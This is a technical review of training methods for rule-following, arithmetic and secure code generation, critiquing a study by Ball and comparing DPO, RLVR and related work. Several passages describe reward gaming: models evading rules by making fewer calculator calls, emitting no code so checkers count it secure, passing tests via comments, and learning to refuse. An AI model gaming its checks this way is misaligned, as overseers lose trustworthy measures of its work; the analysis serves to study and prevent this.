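Training on general principles lowered violations in arithmetic from 31.4% to 7.8%, a surprisingly large drop given that principles about harm have little to do with the task. Much of the drop probably came from practice on the task and its format, which every trained version had. This practice might also explain a large part of the gains from the other methods. Testing a version trained on ordinary worked examples would show how much it contributed.

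Ball reports variation between seeds for four of the eight trained versions, but not for either version trained on principles. For DPO on human labels, the standard deviation was 1.6 points. If principle-based training varies as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so a gap of 2.6 points could easily arise by chance. The order at the top of the table could also easily be due to chance, because DPO on human labels and outcome-only reinforcement learning are only 1.5 points apart and their 95% confidence intervals (10.8% to 15.4% and 8.6% to 14.6%) overlap widely.

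Writing the specific principles as code brought a smaller gain. Specific principles left violations in 7.5% of outputs, compared with 5.6% to 6.2% for the three methods that used coded rules (excluding the Claude version of CAPE). A team that can describe a rule but can't easily program it may lose only one or two percentage points, though the training algorithms also differed.

### Results beyond the coded rules

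A model can follow the rules better without reasoning better. A trained judge scored arguments, proofs and the correctness of code from 0 to 1, and CAPE with coded rules alone raised the starting checkpoint's scores by only 0.01 or 0.02. The ranking of methods also depends on what the evaluator measures. Outcome-only reinforcement learning left fewer violations of the coded rules than DPO but scored 0.03 lower on all three tasks.

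When the judge took the place of the coded rules in the CAPE loop, scores rose much further.

| Training | Arguments | Proofs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human labels | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| CAPE with a judge, first round | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| CAPE with a judge, second round | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| CAPE with a judge, third round | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Judges of this kind also supplied the training signal, so these scores may exaggerate the improvement. The share of correct final answers, a more independent measure, was also higher after three rounds of CAPE than with DPO: 77.4% versus 69.1% for arguments, 76.2% versus 65.8% for proofs and 80.3% versus 71.6% for code. The quality of the checker mattered here too. With a judge of one billion parameters instead of eight billion, the final scores were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

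Ball also added DPO on human preferences after CAPE. The violation rate on the coded rules rose from 2.5% to 2.9%, while the win rate, the share of comparisons in which an evaluator preferred the model's answer, rose from 56.1% to 63.7%. DPO alone had a win rate of 52.4%. The gain in win rate is worth four more violations per 1,000 outputs, and part of the increase in violations may be noise. However, Ball does not say which model's answers were used for comparison, which makes the win rates harder to interpret.

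Other developers have also put preference training last. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes training Llama 4 Maverick with a light round of SFT, then reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO to fix remaining problems with response quality. Meta found that SFT and DPO could restrict the model's exploration during reinforcement learning, which is a reason to keep them light. CAPE has no reinforcement learning stage, so this reason would not apply to it.

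### Training and testing on the same rules

The methods at the bottom of the table trained on the rules that later scored them. This is reasonable if the rules express exactly what a developer wants, but it gives those methods an advantage over training on human labels, which may reflect other qualities. It also hides any violations the rules miss. In Liu, Ni and colleagues' hospital summaries, a second checker measured about half as much improvement as the training checker. Ball reports no second measurement for the coded rules.

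The table doesn't show whether the sums were right or the programs worked. A model could avoid mismatched calculator calls by making fewer calls, and Ball acknowledges that models may satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. The 56.1% win rate is some evidence against such evasion, since evaluators would probably not favour evasive answers, but it can't rule out evasion on a minority of prompts.

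The violations in the table vary in seriousness, and Ball sorts the rules into objective correctness, safety and governance, and preferences about structure, such as reasoning before a conclusion. CAPE had a lower violation rate than DPO in all three groups, with 1.2% against 7.6% for correctness, 0.3% against 3.2% for safety and 1.0% against 4.8% for structure. CAPE's lead therefore does not come only from learning stylistic rules that human labellers ignored.

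### An unidentified model and missing data

Ball gives the starting checkpoint as Llama-4-8B-Instruct, but Meta's announcement covers no model of that size. In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth. Meta's model page, *Llama 4*, still offered only those two released models in May 2026. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public information, lists one smaller related model, a safety classifier with 12 billion parameters.

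The other Llama 4 models in Ball's experiment have the same problem. They include the open extractor, which has 70 billion parameters, and judges with one, three and eight billion. All four sizes exist in the older Llama 3 family, so Ball may have written the wrong generation number. But without a correction, readers can't tell which model broke a rule in 35.1% of outputs.

The 93% reduction, from 35.1% to 2.5%, is also measured against an instruction-tuned model, although Ball labels it "Base model". The model is unidentified, so nobody can establish whether its earlier training included similar rules.

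Ball published the rules, the format of the extracted records and the training settings, but withheld the full training datasets and the trained models. Ball says the datasets contain proprietary medical data, but that doesn't explain why the arithmetic, code and citation examples are unavailable, since their stated sources are all public. Ball offers synthetic versions of the data instead. An outside team could use these with a known model to test whether the method works, but could not verify the reported figures.

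Ball's code-safety data has 22,500 examples, but HumanEval has only 164 problems and MBPP has 974, so at most about 5% of the examples can be distinct problems from these two benchmarks. The rest must be synthetic or variations on the same problems. If similar examples appear in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures performance on familiar material, and the violation rate on new code could be higher.

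Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. Ball writes that DPO levels off at a violation rate of about 10% during training, but the table gives its final average as 13.1%. The 10% may refer to arithmetic alone, where DPO ended at 10.2%, but Ball compares it with 2.5%, which is CAPE's average over all three tasks. The cost estimate gives $50,000 to $150,000 for labelling 10,000 examples with five comparisons each at $5 to $15 per comparison, but the correct total is $250,000 to $750,000. Neither error changes the order of the methods, but both make the missing data and models a more serious problem.

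### Agreement with other experiments

The best-supported part of Ball's ranking is that training on the relevant rules works better than training on a related goal. Yu found the same with DPO, where training on labels from the gate left fewer than half as many violating runs as training on labels that marked only successful attacks. Shen found the same with reinforcement learning, where a penalty for violations made them much rarer. In all three experiments, the rules used in training also determined the final score.

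Shen's agents broke more rules after training on completed work alone, whereas outcome-only reinforcement learning cut violations by two-thirds in Ball's experiment. Different incentives probably explain the different results. In Ball's experiment, passing a rounded number to a calculator earns no extra reward and can make the final answer wrong.

Other experiments also indicate that the checker's quality matters. Peng and colleagues' model did much worse when a judge without long reasoning supplied part of the reward. They changed only the judge, so the cause is clearer than in Ball's comparison of two extractors.

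It is much less certain whether DPO or reinforcement learning works better. With the same coded rules, Ball's DPO version had a violation rate 0.4 points lower than the reinforcement learning version. But Pyatkin and colleagues found that GRPO clearly beat DPO on IFEval. Their DPO pairs came from other models, and Ball used PPO instead of GRPO, so neither result shows which method is better in general.

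Other studies also give little reason to expect a large benefit from repairs. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, adding repairs to ordinary preference pairs gained less than one point, and SFT on repairs alone did harm, as it also did in Jiang and colleagues' work. CAPE's larger and more varied data may avoid that harm, but these results are more consistent with a gain of 0.2 points from correction than with a gain of 3.3.

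## Arithmetic

A model solving a maths problem can calculate badly or calculate the wrong thing. Most researchers check only the final answer, which doesn't distinguish these faults and misses them when the answer is still correct.

### Four kinds of fault

Suppose a school has seven classes of 23 pupils, 14 pupils are ill, and each bus seats 40. How many buses does the school need to take everyone else on a trip? A correct solution computes 7 × 23 = 161, subtracts 14 to get 147, and uses a calculator to divide by 40. The result is 3.675, so the school needs four buses.

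Three programs could check the solution. An answer check compares the final number with the known answer. A step check recalculates every equation in the working. A tool-argument check compares the number in the calculator call with the number the model has just computed.

| Fault | Working | Answer | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in calculation | 7 × 23 = 151; 151 − 14 = 137; calculator: 137 ÷ 40 = 3.425 | 4 | Step check |
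| Wrong plan (ignores the ill pupils) | 7 × 23 = 161; calculator: 161 ÷ 40 = 4.025 | 5 | Answer check |
| Wrong value passed to the calculator | 7 × 23 = 161; 161 − 14 = 147; calculator: 150 ÷ 40 = 3.75 | 4 | Tool-argument check |
| Answer doesn't match the working | 7 × 23 = 161; 161 − 14 = 147; calculator: 147 ÷ 40 = 3.675 | 3 | Answer check |

The answer check misses the slip and the wrong calculator value because rounding up to a whole bus still gives the correct answer. If the slip had produced 181 instead of 151, the model would have answered five and failed the check. The step check passes the wrong plan because 161 ÷ 40 really is 4.025. To catch that fault without the known answer, a checker must judge whether each step follows from the problem, which usually requires a model.

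Ball's arithmetic violation rates measure how often outputs break rules about the working, such as the calculator rule. Most of the results below instead give the percentage of final answers that are correct.

### Scores after each stage of training

Ettinger and colleagues published Olmo 3's scores after each stage of post-training. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models reason at length first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH and on AIME 2025, a harder competition for school students. The 32B models are the later 3.1 versions.

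| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Instruct 7B | AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| Instruct 32B | MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Instruct 32B | AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Think 7B | MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Think 7B | AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Think 32B | MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Think 32B | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |

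For Instruct 32B on MATH, DPO reduced the number of wrong answers by 48%, and RLVR then reduced the remainder by 51%. The Think models had little room to improve on MATH. On AIME 2025, extending RLVR from 750 to 2,300 steps raised Think 32B's score from 72.5% to 78.1%.

The developers trained the Instruct models from the Think SFT checkpoints. When further SFT taught the 7B model to answer briefly, its MATH score fell from 94.4% to 65.1%. Much of that drop probably occurred because the model wrote out less of its working, rather than because it lost mathematical knowledge.

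Before post-training, the 7B and 32B base models scored 40.0% and 43.8% on MATH, and 75.5% and 80.6% on the easier GSM8K. These scores come from a separate test suite for base models, so the difference between 40.0% and 65.1% doesn't measure the effect of SFT. Much of the base models' ability came from midtraining, which raised the 7B model's average on three maths tests from 23.5% to 59.8%.

Ettinger and colleagues also applied DPO and RLVR separately to the Think 7B SFT checkpoint. On AIME 2025, DPO reached 62.7%, RLVR 62.4%, and DPO followed by RLVR 64.2%, though each score comes from a single evaluation. DPO needed no checker, because each pair consisted of an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with the larger model's answer marked as better. SFT on the larger model's answers alone lowered the AIME score of a development checkpoint from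 58.8% to 52.8%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 66.3%. As in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the contrast between the answers mattered more than the quality of the better one.

RLVR had smaller effects a year earlier in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term. The 8B model scored 76.2% on GSM8K after SFT, 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after RLVR. Its MATH scores at the same stages were 31.5%, 42.0% and 43.7%. At 70B, RLVR left the GSM8K score at 93.5% and raised the MATH score by 0.7 points. At 405B, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4% to 59.9%, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3%.

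### Accuracy is an indirect measure

A model's accuracy on math problems can rise without any improvement in its arithmetic. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 problems wrong, 20 because of bad plans and 10 because of arithmetic errors. If training reduces the bad plans to 5 and leaves the arithmetic errors unchanged, accuracy rises from 70% to 85%. On competition problems, where choosing a method is often the hard part, a large share of the gains may come from better planning.

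Scores also depend on factors other than mathematical ability. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to answers in the wrong format or with other repetitive errors. A model may also have seen the test problems in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues tested for this by training the Olmo 3 base model with random rewards, which can bring out memorised answers. Its scores did not improve, which suggests that the team had removed the test problems from the training data.

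### Whether RLVR adds ability

RLVR might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these effects with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its expected pass@k on that problem is

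1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten answers are correct, the estimated pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 53%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

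Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that across several model families, models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

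| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, pass@1 nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. On AIME 2024, a similarly trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. The base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

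Their table also shows that by step 150, test pass@1 had gained 14.9 of its eventual 18.1 points, while pass@256 had lost only 0.8 points. Most of the pass@256 loss came later. In a comparison of this 150-step GRPO model with models trained using five other algorithms, three of the other models had a slightly higher test pass@256 than the base model.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why pass@256 falls late in training. RLVR commonly samples eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on a few solutions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the data, the last 15 raised average pass@1 on two hard tests only from 37.3%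 to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Training only on problems where all eight attempts failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO's rescaling would give no signal from such a group, but an unscaled penalty can still make the failed attempts less likely and leave more probability for other answers. During ordinary RLVR, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts also became solvable, although a larger number stopped being solvable. Failing all 256 attempts doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach, because a model with a 0.2% chance of success on each attempt would fail them all 60% of the time.

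*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason why the two sides may be describing the same process. The chance of completing a long solution shrinks with every step. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it would probably not have solved in 256 attempts before.

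Other evidence is mixed. Reinforcement learning on the Olmo 3 base model raised pass@32 on AIME, but the base model might catch up if given more than 32 attempts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end. This suggests that RLVR can build new behaviour, but not necessarily that the trained model can solve problems its base could not. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites ProRL, a long training run that kept expanding the range of solvable problems on some hard coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. The survey attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suited the task.

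Pass@1 matters most to a user who receives one answer, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts nearly always gives that user a wrong answer. The loss at high k matters to a developer who samples many answers and filters them with a checker, because the checker can't select a correct answer that the model no longer produces.

### Correct answers from faulty working

Rewarding the final answer encourages sound working only indirectly. Suppose a model's working is sound in 40% of attempts. Sound working leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty working 10%. Sound attempts get more reward on average, so training should make them more common. But 6 of every 42 correct answers still come from faulty working, and they get the same reward as the rest. If faulty working reached the right answer half the time, as it might when rounding hides errors, 30 of every 66 correct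 answers would come from faulty working.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that RLVR improves the reasoning, starting early in training. It introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every K up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found that the base model overtook the same trained model as K increased when only answers counted, so lucky guesses may explain part of that advantage.

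Lucky guesses probably don't explain all the correct answers to problems that a model rarely solves. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six, respectively. Because this check required only one sound solution per problem, it gives little indication of how often the working behind a correct answer is faulty.

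RLVR can also reward shortcuts. The survey cites work on combinatorial optimisation, such as finding the best arrangement of many items, in which the gains came from superficial rules of thumb. For arithmetic, the reward could include a check on the steps with little extra computation, because a program can recalculate 7 × 23 almost instantly.

### Problems without an answer

If the bus problem didn't give the number of seats, the right response would be to say that it can't be solved. A model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for saying so, so guessing a typical number of seats is always at least as good a strategy.

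Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using maths problems with missing or ambiguous information. In some cases, standard reinforcement learning reduced models' refusal rate by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models recovered much of their ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to unfamiliar maths problems and factual questions. T-Tech's developers similarly added training examples in which no available tool was suitable.

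Adding unanswerable problems could teach a model to give up too easily. Suppose 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which. Declining then yields an average reward of 0.1. If the model solves only 5% of the answerable problems of some hard type, attempting one yields an average of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the model gets more reward by declining even though most of these problems have an answer. Shi and colleagues report a small loss of accuracy, which suggests that their models learned to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems reasonably well.

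### Plain calculation in frontier models

Frontier models have won medals in international mathematics competitions but can still make mistakes when adding long numbers. *AI-rithmetic*, a 2026 study, found that the accuracy of every frontier model it tested fell significantly as the number of digits increased. Misaligned digits (adding 387 to 4,512 as if it were 3,870) and failed carries (58 + 67 = 115) together explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each carry fails independently 1% of the time, a sum with 20 carries is correct only 82% of the time.

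In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak gave models the same multiplication problems in the form of numerals, words, images and speech. The models perceived the numbers accurately but failed to multiply long ones exactly, so perception doesn't seem to be the main difficulty.

Newer models do better on a small informal test. In the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got 35 out of 35 on multiplications ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. No model had solved the longest problem in May 2025, but its answer key contained a rounding error at the time, so a correct answer would not have matched it. The digits of that problem's factors also run in sequence, so models are more likely to have seen the product in their training data.

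A calculator that is exact for whole numbers of this length avoids both misalignment and failed carries. It doesn't correct a bad plan, a wrong input or a final answer that differs from its result. Ball's starting checkpoint had a calculator and still broke an arithmetic rule in 31.4% of outputs.

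## Code safety

Vulnerabilities are harder to detect than arithmetic errors because insecure code usually gives the right output on ordinary input and fails only under attack. Safe code must perform its task and contain no known class of vulnerability. The usual reference for these classes is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of software flaw maintained by the US non-profit MITRE.

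SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. Here is a vulnerable line that looks up a user by name, followed by its repair:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both lines find Anna. But if someone types `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, the vulnerable line produces a condition that is always true, and the database returns every user. The repaired line sends the query and the name separately, so the database looks for a user with that exact name and finds nobody.

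Writing such a flaw by accident is a different failure from agreeing to write malicious code. A model should refuse a request for ransomware, but refusing to write a login page would not help the user. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-14B for both failures before training it. The model responded safely to 99.1% of requests for help with cyberattacks, but wrote secure code for only 39.6% of the prompts in CodeLMSec, a benchmark of tasks that tend to elicit known weaknesses. Training against one failure can worsen the other. ProSec, an earlier method that trains on preference pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, raised the CodeLMSec figure to 52.1% but lowered the share of safe responses to cyberattack requests to 82.5%.

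### What each kind of checker catches

A static analyser reads code without running it and looks for known patterns, such as a call to eval(), so it misses flaws that its rules don't cover. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. An analyser can also flag harmless code, because it doesn't establish that an attack would work.

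A security test runs the program on an attack input. A failure is strong evidence of a real vulnerability, but a pass shows only that this attack didn't work. Somebody also has to write the tests for each task, and vulnerable code can easily pass bad tests. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found that many tests in an earlier collection inspected the source text, so a program could sometimes pass by including certain comments. They rewrote the tests and added a control to check that vulnerable code still fails when the lines of the real repair are pasted in as comments.

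A trained vulnerability detector is a language model that judges whether code is vulnerable. It can assess fragments that don't compile, which some analysers can't process, but it makes many mistakes. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with eight billion parameters. On average across four benchmarks, it caught 81.2% of vulnerable samples, and 59.4% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable (its precision). If half the samples were vulnerable, it would also flag about 56% of the safe ones. GPT-4.1 caught 75.9% of vulnerable samples with almost the same precision.

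An empty file passes all three kinds of checker, so a model can lower its vulnerability count by writing less code or code that doesn't work.

### Measuring security and function together

A security score alone can be misleading. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SafeCoder, an SFT method that also trains the model away from insecure examples, raised the share of secure outputs on CodeLMSec from 39.6% to 97.9%. But the share of Python programs that passed both the functional and security tests in the CWEval benchmark fell from 48% to 20%, and the share of harmless cybersecurity questions the model answered fell from 90.1% to 26.3%.

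The most useful figure is the share of all outputs that both work and are secure. The share of working programs that are vulnerable can be misleading. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 programs work and 50 of those are secure, so 37.5% of the working programs are vulnerable. If training leaves 40 working programs, 30 of them secure, that rate falls to 25%, but users get 20 fewer working, secure programs. Ball's violation rates for code don't measure whether the programs worked.

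### Vulnerability rates of current models

In October 2026, Wu, Ge and colleagues published results for six coding agents on 450 tasks derived from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. In each task, the agent writes a function, a file or a larger part of a project from a description that covers only what the software should do. The agents wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. But the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so in 16.4% to 24.7%.

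In one task, the agent had to rebuild a Java service that imports archives of files in YAML, a common format for settings. Kimi-K3 wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 functional tests. But it used the YAML library's default loader, which lets anyone who uploads a file choose which Java classes the program creates objects from, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed.

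The researchers also reran four agents, adding one sentence to each task to request code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working | Working, with reminder | Working and secure | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
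| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

With the reminder, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs that were vulnerable fell from 72% to 47%. The model could evidently avoid many of these flaws but didn't do so by default, and training might change that.

The reminder helped little with some weaknesses. Without it, the six agents together wrote working, secure code in 34.3% of memory-safety tasks, but in only 2.4% of tasks where an attacker could make a server contact a forbidden address and 0.7% of tasks where the program could reveal private data. The last two rates stayed low even with the reminder. A model can infer the need for a bounds check from the code, but which data a user may see depends on a policy that the specification left out.

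These figures are not estimates for everyday programming, because every task comes from code where a serious flaw had already occurred. For the public vulnerabilities, the researchers also favoured large projects and extensive repairs.

Rates of insecure code are lower on CWEval's short tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 32 models on its 119 tasks, with 100 samples per task. For the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's figure fell by 17.5 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, but all of that drop came with GPT-5. Google's figure hardly changed between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the share of its programs that worked rose from 69% to 94% and the share that both worked and were secure rose by about as much.

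General training has therefore made models more likely to write usable, secure code. Google's models improved mostly because more of their code works, and OpenAI's mostly because their code has fewer vulnerabilities. Successive models also differ in pretraining and size, so post-training may not account for all of these gains. Both companies have since released newer models.

Newer models can reintroduce flaws that their predecessors avoided. On one task, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that searched for the user's term as plain text, but their successors' code treated it as a regular expression. This is a search pattern, and an attacker can write one that uses up the computer's resources. Two other weaknesses remained in nearly all the working code from almost every model. One was log injection, where an attacker puts a line break in a message to forge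 an entry in the program's log.

The library a program uses can matter as much to its security as the model that writes the code. Among working programs that checked signed login tokens, 73% of those written in Go were vulnerable, compared with 4% of those written in Python. The Python library will not decode a token unless the programmer names the signing algorithm, so nearly every Python program names one.

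Developers publish little on code safety. *Beyond Passing Tests*, an October 2026 review that tracks which evaluations accompany new models, lists no security evaluation of generated code from OpenAI for any release between GPT-5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Preference training on secure and insecure pairs

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) compares several training methods on the same data. GPT-4o wrote about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs, with an explanation of each flaw. The researchers fine-tuned four models on the explanations and secure programs, then applied DPO, SimPO (a DPO variant that needs no reference model), or LPO (their own method).

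In the SQL example, the vulnerable and repaired programs differ only in the query. Localized preference optimization (LPO) compares the probabilities of only the differing tokens and applies an SFT loss to the rest of the secure program. The table shows results for StarCoder2-7B. The security column gives the share of valid programs on the SecurityEval benchmark in which CodeQL or Bandit, another analyser, found an issue. The last column gives the share of separate programming problems that the model solved.

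| Training | Programs with an issue | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| SFT | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| SFT, then SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| SFT, then LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without the SFT loss on shared code | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| LPO on data before analyser-guided repair | 30.7% | 36.1% |

DPO added nothing to SFT for this model and little for the other three. The researchers attribute this to the ordinary preference loss, which spreads its signal over the whole program although only a few tokens determine its security. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can go wrong when two answers have similar internal representations, which may also be relevant because these pairs are nearly identical. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which wrote secure code in 88.9% of cases after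 SFT and 88.3% after further DPO.

The quality of the pairs mattered about as much as the algorithm. Analysers found issues in 37.4% of the GPT-4o programs that were meant to be secure, and LPO on these uncorrected pairs was barely better than SFT on the corrected ones. One round of repair based on the analysers' reports reduced the share to 12.7%. Three rounds reduced it to 9.4% but made the programs needlessly complicated, and the model trained on them solved fewer problems.

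LPO also improved security on weaknesses not covered in training. When the training data excluded every CWE in two of the test benchmarks, StarCoder2's rate on SecurityEval was 16.6%, still below the original 56.3%.

Models trained to write safer code sometimes solve fewer problems. With Mistral-7B, LPO lowered the share of programs with a security issue from 27.4% after SFT to 14.7%, but the share of problems solved fell from 37.1% to 28.7%. The study measured security and function on different tasks, so it doesn't show how many programs were both working and secure. It used CodeQL and Bandit both to guide repairs to the training data and to score programs, which probably favours every model trained on that data.

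### Teaching the rules, then rewarding secure code

Liu and colleagues adapted deliberative alignment to secure coding. If a user asks for Python code to load a YAML file, for example, the model's reasoning should include the relevant CWE and lead it to use yaml.safe_load instead of yaml.load. They call the SFT stage "rule learning."

The developers then applied GRPO, using the analyser CodeGuru to check security and unit tests to check ordinary coding problems. At first, the model learned to give answers without code, which always counted as secure. The developers changed the reward for security tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for vulnerable code. Refusing still gave a higher average reward than writing code whenever the model had less than an 80% chance of writing secure code. But the training mix also included ordinary coding problems and basic security questions, on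 which refusals received no reward.

| Measure for Qwen2.5-14B | Before training | After rule learning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec: secure | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CyberSecEval: secure | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CWEval, Python: working and secure | 48% | 52% | 52% |
| Harmless requests answered with secure code | 83.9% | 84.7% | 97.3% |
| HumanEval+: working | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

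Unlike SafeCoder, this training preserved the model's coding ability and made it refuse fewer harmless requests. The trained model scored nearly perfectly on CodeLMSec but barely improved on CWEval. The CWEval scores are all multiples of four percentage points, which suggests that there were 25 Python tasks and that the model passed only one more than before.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of two models. The 32-billion-parameter version of PurpCode wrote secure code for 94.8% of CodeLMSec prompts, compared with 64.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. On CWEval, where the code also had to work, PurpCode scored 48% and Sonnet 4 scored 76%. PurpCode's developers attribute its lower CWEval score to weaker general coding ability.

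### A vulnerability detector as the reward

An analyser is often too slow to check the thousands of programs that a model writes during reinforcement learning. In SecCoderX, Wu, Du and colleagues use their trained detector instead. They generated 24,000 coding prompts, each likely to induce one particular CWE. The detector receives the number of that CWE and checks for it specifically. This raised its recall from 78.8% to 81.2% and its precision from 54.0% to 59.4%, but it also means the reward may not reflect other flaws in the same program.

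The reward never tests whether the code works. It compares each new program with the one the model wrote for the same prompt before training:

reward = F + V + L + V × L × (1 + A).

F is 1 for correct formatting. V is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. A measures how similar the two programs' structures are, from 0 to 1.

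A secure program of similar length with A = 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6, and a vulnerable one of similar length earns 2. An empty program counts as secure but earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, less than the vulnerable program. The formula therefore discourages deleting code, though training with it can't teach a model to fix a program that never worked.

The table compares SecCoderX with SafeCoder and ProSec on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over CyberSecEval and CWEval. The combined score is the average of the programs' function scores, from 0 to 100, with vulnerable programs counted as 0.

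| Training | Secure | Function score | Combined score | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 57.3 | 32.5 | 79.9% |
| SafeCoder (SFT) | 43.7% | 40.4 | 20.2 | 62.1% |
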